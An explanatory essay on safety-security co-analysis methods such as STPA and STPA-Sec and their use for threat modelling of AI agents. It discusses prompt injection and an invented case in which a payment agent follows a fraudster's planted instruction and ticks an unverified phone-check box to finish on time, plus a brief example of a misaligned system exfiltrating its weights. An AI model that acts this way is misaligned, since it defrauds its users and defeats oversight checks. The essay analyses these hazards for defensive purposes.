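# Joint safety and security analysis as a model for AI threat modelling

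## Accidents, attacks and the harms that mix them

Joint safety and security analysis, or co-analysis, searches a system for accidental and deliberate causes of loss, either together or in coordinated steps. Engineers developed it for machines that depend on software, such as cars, aircraft and power plants, where a faulty sensor or a hacker can cause the same crash. AI developers do a related kind of analysis called threat modelling, in which they work out how an AI system might contribute to serious harm and use the answer to decide what to test and what to guard. The engineers' methods may not carry over to AI, because a system that acts on its own can receive a careless order, be tricked by an attacker and make a bad choice itself, all within one task.

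### Two professions

Safety engineers have traditionally worked on unintended harm and security specialists on deliberate harm, and the two fields developed separately. Bieder and Pettersen Gould (2020), in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, describe how industries such as energy, chemicals and transport based their safety practice on earlier incidents, while security, until the end of the Cold War, mostly meant protecting the state against other states. Civilian firms had to consider security only to the extent that they contributed to national defence. Terrorism, above all the attacks of 11 September 2001, forced hazardous industries to manage attacks as well as accidents. Nearly twenty years later, many of them still hesitated between keeping separate safety and security departments and merging them.

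The separation is visible at airports, where security screeners and safety staff have different training, equipment and rules. Safety researchers also want to share their results openly so that others can learn from them, while security researchers may have to keep theirs confidential.

In a chapter of the same volume, Brooks and Coole compared what the safety and security professions teach. Both use the risk management standard ISO 31000 and have similar subject headings, but safety professionals start from hazards, while security professionals start from an adversary's intent and capability. Brooks and Coole therefore think that a merger would dilute both. Their comparison covers workplace safety and corporate security, so it is only indirect evidence about software engineers. But engineering standards are divided in a similar way, with car makers following ISO 26262 for functional safety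 and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity.

Pipes corrode and operators misread dials in much the same way in many places, so analysts can use counts of past accidents to estimate how often to expect more. Blokland and Reniers, writing in Bieder and Pettersen Gould, point out that attackers keep inventing new tactics, so counts of past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. They suggest game theory, the mathematics of opponents who respond to each other, as one replacement.

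Safety engineers have meanwhile had to revise their own account of how accidents happen. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has developed several of the newer methods, explains that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and assume that accidents begin with a component failure. Software rarely fails in that sense. It does what its developers intended, but in a situation they did not anticipate. When an AI system causes harm, it will usually be in the same way, without any component failing.

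### The basic terms

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable, whatever caused it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for one of those newer methods, lists deaths and injuries, property damage, pollution, mission failure and leaks of sensitive information as losses. Although it is a safety manual, it counts a leak, which is a typical security concern, as a loss in the same way as a crash.

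A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers do not control. The hazard is the release, because they can control it. A failed brake is a possible cause of a hazard, but not a hazard in this sense. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, even though a flying aircraft can crash, because a hazard is a state to be prevented and aircraft are meant to fly.

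In security, a threat is a possible deliberate action that could cause a loss, and a vulnerability is a weakness in the system that a threat can exploit. In practice, people use both terms more loosely. NIST's *threat*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects more than twenty definitions, and most of them include any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, such as a flood in the server room. NIST's *vulnerability* similarly includes weaknesses that a threat source could exploit or merely trigger. The narrow sense of "threat" is more useful wherever accidents and attacks must be distinguished.

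Both professions speak of risk. In most of the versions under NIST's *risk*, it is a function of how bad an event would be and how likely the event is. *Definitions*, a glossary from the safety side, is more exact and makes risk the expected value of the severity of harm. If event *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and severity *s<sub>i</sub>*, then

*R = Σ p<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>*

so that a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an explosion costing 50 million dollars is a risk of 50,000 dollars a year. The formula needs a probability, and for a determined attacker nobody can simply read one off the record of past cases.

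The same loss can be described in safety or security terms. In her chapter for Bieder and Pettersen Gould, Leveson illustrates this with a simplified account of Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme. A safety engineer would say that the loss is damage to the centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) and that the hazard is a centrifuge spinning too fast. This can happen if the controller has an incorrect speed reading and orders more speed when the centrifuge is already at its maximum. A broken sensor would be enough to cause the incorrect reading.

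A security analyst would record the same loss and then write down different things. The threat is a saboteur who feeds the controller false readings. The vulnerability is a control system that accepts those readings with nothing independent to check them against. (Leveson treats "hazard" and "vulnerability" as basically equivalent. There is some use in keeping them apart, since the unchecked reading can sit in the plant for years without hurting anything, whereas the excess speed is what wrecks the machine.)

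A mechanical speed limiter would prevent the damage whether the cause was an accident or an attack. Leveson concludes from cases like this that intent is not very important when the aim is to prevent losses.

### AI agents and what a threat model is for

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a code environment. For example, an agent can buy someone a plane ticket to Lisbon, while a plain chatbot can only suggest a flight.

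Agents read a great deal of material that their users did not write, which makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, where a third party plants text in that material so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The user may never see the planted text. Prompt injection works because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and has to infer which words carry authority. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses the term slightly differently, for a user telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The paper also mentions a defence that trains models to give some instructions priority over others.

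Developers use a threat model to decide which capabilities and behaviours to test. For deliberate misuse, Shah and colleagues outline a procedure in which analysts characterise the people who might want to do harm and write realistic accounts of how an AI system could help them. The analysts use these accounts to derive capability thresholds, the levels at which access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm compared with existing tools. Evaluators then devise proxy tasks for the dangerous capability. For example, because they cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon, they can check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the relevant biology.

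Setting a threshold takes a lot of work. Someone has to decide, for instance, how much help counts as meaningful and which weapons are in scope. Thresholds and tests are based on the threat model, so a route to harm that is missing from it gets neither.

Testers need to know both what an agent can do and its propensity, meaning how often it behaves in a given way under stated conditions. An agent that falsifies a record once in a million tasks calls for different precautions from one that does so every day, even though both are capable of it.

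### DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues sort harms from AI into four areas.

| Area | What puts a harm in this area | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intends the harm, against the developer's wishes | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The system gives confident answers that it knows to be wrong, and human overseers accept them |
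| Mistakes | A short series of outputs causes harm that the system did not know about and the user did not ask for | An agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any single one of them would not have prevented the harm | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, and humanity gradually loses control |

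Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes mainly by whether the AI system produces harmful output knowingly, and they define "knowingly" broadly. A system counts as knowing if the reason for the harmful output is intrinsic, meaning that it lies in the model or its training, even if the model could not put that reason into words. If the reason is extrinsic, meaning that it lies in the surroundings, the harm is a mistake. In their example, an AI system tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and has not said so.

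Mistakes and structural risks differ in how long their causes take to unfold. Circumstances stay roughly constant during a mistake, whereas a structural harm builds up slowly enough that people would in principle have time to counteract it.

The grouping is meant to put together harms that call for similar countermeasures. Shah and colleagues say that the areas overlap and do not cover every possibility. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company. They expect that applying the countermeasures from each area involved will be useful against such combinations, and they leave measures specific to combinations for future work.

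The paper covers only harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. It also excludes mistakes, partly because defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop an honest error. That seems right for an error that happens by itself, but it is less clear for one that disables a defence just before an adversary encounters it.

### A case that fits none of the four

In an invented example, an office manager tells an AI agent to pay everything in the invoices folder by five o'clock. She means the six bills she has approved, but the folder also collects whatever arrives by email. A fraudster has sent in a notice that looks as if it came from a regular supplier. It includes an instruction, written for any software that reads it, to update the supplier's record with a new account number before paying. The firm's payment system accepts a new account number only after someone ticks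 a box to confirm that they have telephoned the supplier. The agent can't make phone calls, but it ticks the box so that it can finish by five, and the money goes to the fraudster.

The loss required all three contributions. If the manager had listed her six bills, the agent would not have acted on the notice. Without the notice, the agent would have followed her loose instruction and paid some genuine bills a little early. If the agent had left the box empty and reported the payment as stuck, someone would have rung the supplier and discovered the fraud.

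None of the four areas fully covers the case. It is not misuse as Shah and colleagues define it, because the user intended no harm and the person who did was a stranger who never had access to the agent. Ticking the box looks like misalignment, at least if training rewarded finished tasks more than honest records. But the harm also depended on the notice being false, which the agent did not know, and that suggests a mistake. The case is not a structural risk either, because it unfolded in an afternoon and one change by one party would have prevented it.

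Sorting by intent does not help much either. Blokland and Reniers, in their chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould, represent people's objectives as arrows and say that two parties are in conflict when the angle between their arrows exceeds 90 degrees. The fraudster's arrow points against the manager's, while the agent's is almost parallel to hers because she and the agent are both trying to get the bills paid. Yet it was the agent that put a false statement into the record.

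A mixed pathway, like this one, is a route to a loss that requires at least two of the following: human misuse or carelessness, an outside attack, and the agent's own choices.

Separate analyses can all miss a mixed pathway, even when each examines part of it. Suppose four teams examine the payment agent. The misuse team tests malicious requests, but the manager's request is not malicious. The security team plants false notices and finds that the agent sometimes accepts them as real, but rates the problem as contained because no account number changes without a telephone call. The team looking for misaligned behaviour catches the agent ticking boxes it should leave alone, but rates the finding as minor because every account number in its tests is genuine and no money goes astray. An ordinary safety review notes that staff write loose instructions, but it also relies on the telephone call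 to prevent harm. Each judgement is reasonable given what the team tested, but two of the teams rely on a safeguard that a third has seen the agent defeat, and nobody is responsible for comparing the findings.

A good team taking the piecemeal approach might have caught this particular case, since a filter for planted instructions would probably have stopped the payment, and so would a box that only a human can tick. This supports what Shah and colleagues expect about combinations. But a firm pays for such measures only when somebody has rated the problem as serious, and in this case the ratings were wrong.

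A threat model for AI agents has to deal with a person's carelessness or malice, an attacker's input and the agent's own choices, in any combination. Can one analysis cover all three?

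## How STPA finds hazards in a control structure

One candidate is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas teach in their handbook. It models people, software and machinery together, and analysts ask the same questions about each. Most companies that use it have been concerned with accidents, and its logic is easiest to see in a case with no attacker.

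### Accidents in which nothing breaks

An airliner's thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards to help it stop on the runway. Opening them in the air is dangerous, so software on the Airbus A320 keeps them shut until it detects a landing. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) gives the conditions as a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. One A320 landed on a very wet runway, where its wheels slid over the water instead of spinning up. The pilots could not get reverse thrust until nine seconds after touchdown. The plane ran off the end of the runway, crashed and caught fire, although its parts had worked as their designers intended.

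Older methods of safety analysis are poorly suited to an accident like this. Fault tree analysis starts from a bad outcome and works back to the events that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the ways each component could fail to the effects of each failure. Both treat an accident as a chain of events in which each causes the next. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure. Engineers prevent such accidents by breaking the chain, for instance with a barrier or a stronger tank.

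Chains also lend themselves to arithmetic. If events *A* and *B* are independent, then

*P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)*

so two brake channels that each fail once in 10,000 landings would fail together only once in 100 million. The trouble is that events in a complex system are often not independent. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for clearing the smoke, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered it. Anyone who had multiplied the chance of a battery fault by the chance of a smoke-clearing fault would have got a reassuring number that meant nothing.

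Leveson's alternative is the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. In STAMP, a loss occurs when nothing adequately enforces a constraint on the system's behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Many things can enforce a constraint, including a mechanical interlock, a checklist, a regulator and an insurer. Enforcement can fail because a part breaks, so STAMP still covers the burst tank. It also covers the A320, where the software enforced one constraint (no reverse thrust in the air) so strictly that the pilots could not satisfy another (slow down once on the ground).

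### The deceleration hazards

STPA applies these assumptions to a particular design in four steps. Analysts choose the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for commands that could lead to a hazard, and work out why those commands might occur. Leveson and Thomas use an airliner's wheel brakes as their main example.

For an airliner on the ground, the losses include death, injury and damage to the aircraft. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects. Preventing this requires control over how the aircraft speeds up, slows down and steers, and each of these has its own narrower hazards. The ones for slowing down are:

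- The aircraft slows too little on landing, while taxiing or after the crew abandon a takeoff.
- It slows unevenly and swerves towards something.
- It slows during takeoff after V1, the point beyond which stopping is more dangerous than carrying on.

Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that would prevent it. For example, the aircraft must start to slow within a certain number of seconds of landing and must slow at a certain minimum rate. They leave specific equipment out of the constraints at this stage, because naming a solution too early can keep them from considering a better one.

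These hazards also show that a reliable brake can be unsafe. The crew need the brake to come on promptly and at full strength after touchdown, but if it did the same during takeoff, after V1, it could kill them.

### The control structure and the process model

The control structure is a model of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. Authority runs from top to bottom. In the brake example, the flight crew are at the top, the wheel brakes are at the bottom, and a computer called the Brake System Control Unit, which includes the autobrake, is between them. Because pilots are busy at touchdown, they can arm the autobrake in advance to start braking once the aircraft has landed. They can also brake by hand, bypassing the computer, or switch the computer off.

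The crew and the computer are both controllers, meaning that they issue commands. Analysts give each controller responsibilities and work out from these what information it needs:

| Responsibility | What the controller needs to know | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The computer brakes automatically after a landing | Whether the aircraft has landed | Switches that detect weight on the wheels |
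| The computer pulses the brakes in a skid | Whether the aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds and an inertial unit, which measures the aircraft's own motion |
| The crew switch the computer off if it malfunctions | Whether it is malfunctioning | A fault warning |

A controller's process model is the information it holds about the thing it controls. For a pilot this is a belief, and for the autobrake it is a stored value, such as "on the ground" or "in the air". Both act on this information, even when it doesn't match what the aircraft is doing.

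An arrow from one controller to another means only that the first can send the second a command. The second might not obey, and sometimes it should not. For example, pilots can refuse an instruction from air traffic control if following it would endanger the flight. The diagram also leaves out most physical relationships, such as which parts are next to each other, so it is a poor tool for judging whether a fire would spread between them.

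Drawing the control structure can reveal a flaw before the analysis goes any further. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a diagram with just four boxes, from one of the company's systems. The team saw immediately that one controller lacked feedback it needed to make decisions. Holthaus finds that most software developers design the command path carefully but spend less time on the feedback path, if they think about it at all.

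### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Analysts next take each command and ask when it could lead to a hazard. A command that could do so in some context is an unsafe control action, and so is a failure to give one. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types:

| Type | Example with the autobrake | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The pilots have armed the autobrake, but it does not brake as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing | Too little deceleration |
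| Giving the command | It brakes during a normal takeoff | Deceleration after V1 |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts braking too long after touchdown | Too little deceleration |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | It stops braking before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed | Too little deceleration |

Braking too weakly, or more on one side than the other, also counts as giving an unsafe command. The same four types apply to people. The crew might fail to switch off a malfunctioning computer, or they might switch off a healthy one when they need it to control a skid.

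The context is essential because braking is safe in some situations and unsafe in others. The context must be the true state of the aircraft, not the controller's model of it. For example, "the autobrake brakes during takeoff" is an unsafe control action. Analysts look later for its possible causes, such as the autobrake having wrongly registered that the aircraft is landing.

Leveson and Thomas say the four types are "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in how long it lasts. But the analyst still has to identify the contexts. An analyst who forgets that crews sometimes abandon a takeoff will not ask whether the autobrake would work when they do.

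STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard already exists, and then judge whether the safeguard is good enough. For example, pilots can brake by hand if the autobrake does nothing, but they may notice too late. This rule would have helped with the payment agent described earlier, where two teams gave little weight to a problem because staff were supposed to telephone the supplier.

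### Why the autobrake might not brake

In the last step, analysts look for loss scenarios, the sets of causes that could lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard. Suppose the aircraft has landed and the armed autobrake does not brake. The computer may have broken down or lost power. Its program may be faulty, for example because it assumes that an earlier brake command worked. The process model may also be wrong even if the computer and its program are sound.

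One possibility is that the autobrake wrongly registers the aircraft as stopped. While the computer is controlling a skid, the measured wheel speed may briefly fall to zero even though the aircraft is still moving. If the autobrake treats zero wheel speed as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, it will not brake.

Another is that the autobrake believes the aircraft is still in the air, because it has not received a signal that the wheels have touched down. Leveson and Thomas list several reasons why this might happen:

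- The wheels slide over water on the runway and do not spin fast enough.
- A filter delays the wheel-speed signal.
- A crosswind landing produces conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground.
- A wheel-speed sensor fails.
- A switch that detects whether the aircraft is on the ground fails.

Only the failed sensor and the failed switch are broken parts. An engineer using FMEA would probably find both, but could easily miss the wet runway, the filter and the crosswind.

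A wrong process model is an important cause because a controller can follow its instructions perfectly and still do the wrong thing. Better parts may not help. If the wheels have locked, a more reliable sensor will still correctly show that they are not turning. The designers would do better to compare the wheel speed with a measurement that does not depend on the wheels, such as one from the inertial unit.

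Wrong process models have contributed to real accidents. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the movement caused false signals from the leg sensors. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2019), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, describes a Learjet 60 that crashed in South Carolina in 2008 as its pilots tried to abandon a takeoff. A tyre had exploded and damaged the landing gear sensors, and the computer then ignored the pilots' commands for reverse thrust. The burst tyre alone does not explain why the pilots could not use a working engine to slow down.

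Analysts also consider how braking can go wrong when the autobrake's commands are correct. A wiring error may stop a command from reaching the brakes, or the brakes may respond too slowly. A faulty hydraulic valve may apply the brakes during takeoff without a command. An attacker could cause many of the same problems deliberately, for example by sending the computer false wheel speeds, and STPA-Sec adds such actions to the scenarios.

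Engineers can trace each scenario back through an unsafe control action to a hazard and a loss. This shows them why a design change matters and which parts of the analysis to revisit if the design changes again.

### STPA at Google

Some of the most detailed accounts of STPA in use come from Google, which began training its staff in the method in 2021. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), citing Falzone and Thomas's *STPA at Google* (2021), reports that two engineers working part-time on a five-month pilot likely prevented at least four major incidents. These figures suggest that STPA can be effective while taking little staff time. But the number of incidents prevented is a judgement, since incidents that did not happen cannot be observed, and Thomas, a co-author of the STPA handbook, may not be impartial.

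Google's engineers describe another case in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), published by the computing association USENIX. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) A Google program reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota. Reducing the quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. The engineers had concentrated on getting the adjustment right and understood less well how the program got its data on each service's usage.

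In 2021 the program received far too low a figure for one critical service and used it to calculate a new quota. It waited several weeks before applying the change so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the change caused a significant outage.

During those weeks the system was in a hazardous state, although no loss had yet occurred. Google could have prevented the outage at any point if someone had been looking for the hazard. The case illustrates the theory well, but it is weaker evidence that STPA would have found the problem, because a hazard is easier to find after it has caused an outage.

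A better test came when Google had designed but not yet built a system for adding road closures to Google Maps. Theo Klein, a reliability engineer, recalls in Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that everyone who looked at the design had approved it. He and the developers then spent an hour and a half applying STPA and found about three gaps.

One gap was that the program compared each new list of closures with the previous list and added only what had changed. If it failed to add a closure, that closure would be on both lists the next time, so the program would find no difference and never try again. Google Maps might then send drivers into a parade. The program's process model was wrong because it relied on the previous list matching the map.

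Here the ordinary review and STPA covered the same design, and only STPA found the flaw. But this is one case, and it comes from an enthusiast who says he has been "shouting STPA from the rooftops". The USENIX article reports hundreds of scenarios from analyses that each took engineer-weeks. It does not say how many of these scenarios Google's usual methods would have found.

### Comparisons with older methods

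Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation, STPA found all the scenarios that fault trees, FMEA and similar methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. Leveson later counted about a hundred comparisons, all in favour of the system-theoretic approach. Some were experiments, and companies carried out others on their own systems.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this number. Leveson does not say who ran each comparison, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on STAMP and STPA. People are probably more likely to present there if the method worked for them. Counting scenarios also favours a method that considers every command in four ways, whether or not the extra scenarios matter.

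The most persuasive comparisons are those in which an accident had already happened but the analysts did not know about it, because their results can be checked against a known cause. Leveson and Thomas say that in some of these, only STPA found the cause. But a longer list of scenarios is more likely to include the cause, so a fair test would also count false leads and the hours each team spent.

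Other researchers often repeat the theoretical case for STPA. For example, *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, argues that methods based on a linear chain of events may overlook unsafe interactions. This argument is a good reason to expect STPA to find more hazards, but it doesn't show how many more.

Aviation bodies have also examined the method, though not always independently of its developers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) method and results to support NextGen* (2013) considered whether the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could use STPA for new air traffic concepts. It relied on a single case study by another MIT laboratory. *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test* (MacCafferty and Bumgardner, 2024) also looked at a single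 programme.

The FAA later sponsored a broader evaluation. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) lists participants from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, NASA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Regulators' judgments are useful here because regulators decide what counts as adequate safety evidence. But Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, also co-wrote the FAA's report, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024), so this evaluation was not fully independent either.

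There is good reason to think STPA can find problems with software, people and feedback that other reviews miss. The claim that it also finds everything the older methods find, and at lower cost, relies much more on what its developers say. It would therefore be unwise to abandon fault tree analysis for a safety-critical component such as a pump.

### Judgement, completeness and probability

STPA depends heavily on the people who use it. Holthaus reports that instructors at Google's two-day workshop on control structures had great difficulty teaching participants how much detail to include. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. A diagram with many more becomes hard to analyse, while one with too few may hide the interaction that matters. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Only about half of those who registered for the first one came, and most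 workshop attendees did not later try STPA on their own systems.

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were highly educated and experienced, but the project was not producing the expected results. The audit happened partly by chance and partly because an influential person inside the organisation knew STPA. The auditors used a worksheet based on SAE J3307:2025, a standard that sets out the steps of an STPA and what each should deliver. Such a standard makes it easier to spot a missing step, but a team can complete every step and still overlook an important scenario.

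No one can prove that an STPA analysis is complete. Google's engineers say in the USENIX article that STPA offers a way to find "all of the scenarios" that could violate a safety requirement. But the handbook's list of reasons for a missing touchdown signal ends with "etc.", leaving the analyst to fill in the rest.

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail randomly, as such estimates require. Analysts can still prioritize the scenarios that lead to the worst losses. In the Google podcast, Snover says that the MIT approach expects engineers to solve every problem, as they might for a nuclear plant, and that this does not work for commercial software. Klein's team instead considers how many ways a scenario can occur and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent. This helps the team decide what to fix, but the number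 of ways is a poor substitute for a probability, since one common cause can produce more accidents than ten rare ones.

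## STPA-Sec and other ways to add an attacker to STPA

All the causes in the wheel-brake analysis were accidental, such as a wet runway or a failed switch. William Young, a US Air Force officer, created STPA-Sec to add deliberate causes. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) describe it as a method for a team of security, operations and domain experts. The team looks for the states in which an attack could cause a loss, then constrains the system so that it does not enter them.

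Young and Leveson start with the losses and consider attackers last, whereas security analysts usually start with attackers. Defenders know their own system far better than they know their enemies, and fixing one weakness can stop several kinds of attack, including some that nobody has thought of.

### What changes and what stays the same

An STPA-Sec team chooses losses, draws the control structure and looks for unsafe control actions just as an STPA team does, but some of the terms differ. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, describe analysts who list "vulnerabilities" where an STPA team would list hazards. These vulnerabilities are states of the whole system, such as car doors that a stranger can open, so they are closer to hazards than to weaknesses in a particular part. The four ways in which a command can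 be unsafe stay the same, because a command such as braking after V1 is dangerous whoever is responsible for it.

The attacker enters in the last step. For each unsafe control action, analysts ask how someone could bring it about on purpose as well as how it could happen by accident. Suppose again that the aircraft has landed and the autobrake does not brake when it should:

| Problem | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Effect |
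|---|---|---|---|
| The wheel speed is false | The wheels lock in a skid, so the sensors read zero | Someone spoofs the sensors by sending the computer false readings of zero | The computer registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake |
| The wheel speed is late | A filter delays the signal | Someone floods the data link with other traffic | The computer starts braking too late |
| The wheel speed is missing | A sensor fails | Someone blocks the signal | The computer does not register the landing |
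| The autobrake is in the wrong mode | A wiring fault disarms it | Someone injects a command that disarms it | The crew wait for the computer to brake, and the computer leaves braking to the crew |

Analysts write the scenario down before they consider whether anyone could reach these links on a real airliner.

The three problems with wheel speed involve the same errors in the computer's process model as the accidents did. An analyst who knows that a false zero stops the brakes already knows most of what they need to describe the attack. With the injected mode command, the crew's process model is wrong, because they believe the autobrake is still armed. A clear display of the current mode would help them, unless the attacker can falsify it too.

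The countermeasures carry over less easily. Comparing the wheel speed with the inertial unit's data, which helps in a skid, also protects against a spoofed wheel speed, but only if the attacker cannot reach the inertial unit. Two different instruments are unlikely to fail in a way that makes them agree on a false reading, but an attacker with access to both can make them agree. Authentication, a cryptographic check that a reading comes from the real sensor, would stop the spoofing but would not help with locked wheels, because the real sensor then correctly reports a speed of zero. The team therefore needs to consider whether someone could deliberately defeat each safeguard against accidents.

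### Help with inventing attacks

The table was easy to fill in because each attack had an accidental counterpart, but STPA-Sec generally gives analysts little help in thinking of attacks. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, 2016) applied the method to a hybrid car's battery management system. According to Yu et al., the paper reported that STPA-Sec lacked guidance on deliberate scenarios, ignored data exchanges not directly connected to control, and could not cover properties such as confidentiality.

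Schmittner and colleagues added guide words, short prompts for the analyst to consider at each part of the control loop. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) give three examples in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*: tampered feedback, injection of a manipulated control algorithm, and intentional congestion of the feedback path. For the wheel brakes, the tampering prompt would lead the analyst to the false zero, and the congestion prompt would lead to the late reading. The algorithm prompt would suggest a case missing from the table above, in which someone alters the braking program.

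Schmittner and colleagues concluded that their changes helped them identify high-level security scenarios. They were assessing their own work, but the conclusion is plausible, since a prompt about tampering is likely to make people consider it. The prompt doesn't include how an attacker would tamper with the system, so the team still needs someone who knows about attacks.

Analysts also need to know where an attacker could get in, but a control structure is too abstract to show this. An arrow labelled "wheel speed" might stand for a sensor, a cable and a network that the aircraft's maintenance equipment also uses. STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, maps the control structure to real components and, as Yu et al. explain, adds security constraints to the safety ones. In the brake example, this would lead analysts to examine the maintenance equipment, which would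 not appear in the original diagram because it has no part in braking.

Mapping the abstract diagram to components requires details that designers may not have yet. In *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*, a doctoral thesis on a rival method, Howard (2019) objects that some of the security techniques in STPA-SafeSec require a finished design or even a working system. Changes are expensive by that stage. A team could use the abstract diagram early and do the mapping later, but it would have to do part of the analysis twice.

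Howard also reviews SAFE and Secure, a method by Procter and colleagues that works through a system one component at a time. Analysts classify the inputs that could put a component into a faulty state, whether someone has falsified them or they are simply wrong. They then restrict the inputs, for example with integrity checks or encryption, and look for faults that arise inside the component. The method would catch a false wheel speed from any source. It seems less suited to the disarmed autobrake, where the component may receive a command that looks valid.

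### Leaks that change no command

Suppose someone secretly copies the data passing between a ship and its owner's office. The ship's process model and commands all stay correct. An STPA analyst asks which commands could lead to a hazard, so nothing in the procedure leads the analyst to the eavesdropper. This can happen even when the team has listed leaks of sensitive information among its losses.

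Yu et al. attribute the problem to the control structure, which shows the commands that pass between controllers but not the security of the channels that carry them, and leaves out anything that plays no part in control. In their example of a software update for a car, an STPA-Sec analyst would ask whether the car might accept an illegitimate request or lose a valid response, but would have no direct reason to ask whether someone was eavesdropping. With the first version of his method, which was close to STPA-Sec, Howard also struggled to identify security problems that did not affect safety.

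Yu et al. propose STPA-DFSec, a variant that replaces the control structure with a diagram of data flows. Each box in the diagram represents a function, such as encrypting a message, transmitting it or checking that it is valid. For each function, analysts ask what could go wrong if it is not carried out, is carried out, or takes too long. They then look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, how other functions call it, the computing resources it uses and the links between components.

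Yu et al. tried both methods on a digital car key, with which a driver locks and unlocks a car by smartphone. The phone communicates with a server and a controller in the door. In the STPA-Sec analysis, one command was for the phone to register with the server by sending an account name, a password and an encryption key. In the data-flow analysis, one of the functions behind this command was the encryption of the message. That function could be unsafe in four ways:

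- The phone does not encrypt the data but reports that it has.
- It uses a forged key supplied by an attacker.
- It uses a malicious algorithm.
- It takes so long that the registration fails.

The data-flow analysis was more specific. It had separate scenarios for the skipped encryption, the forged key and the altered algorithm, where the STPA-Sec team would write that someone had maliciously modified the phone's software. But STPA-Sec was better at showing what a problem meant for the user. The same encryption function serves registration, login and locking the door, and a data-flow diagram does not show which of these an attacker has disrupted.

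The case also suggests that the confidentiality gap is narrower than Yu et al. claim. Their STPA-Sec analysis found that registration could succeed while leaking the password, and that someone could intercept and decrypt the message. It found these problems because the analysts had already listed leaks among the system's vulnerabilities, using confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts, and because the command itself carried the password. STPA-Sec would be much less likely to reveal a leak from a log file that no controller reads.

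The comparison gives little evidence of how much either method misses, because Yu et al. carried out both analyses themselves on a key system they call a toy example. They also left development errors and random hardware failures out of scope, so this was a security analysis and not a co-analysis. They suggest combining the variant with other forms of STPA, which would add the missing safety analysis but require the team to keep two diagrams consistent.

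### The ReVolt boat

Torkildson and colleagues investigated whether established security methods could fill the gaps in STPA-Sec. Their case study was ReVolt, a 1:20 scale model of a planned autonomous ship. The model, three metres long and weighing 257 kilograms, was still under development and not yet fully autonomous.

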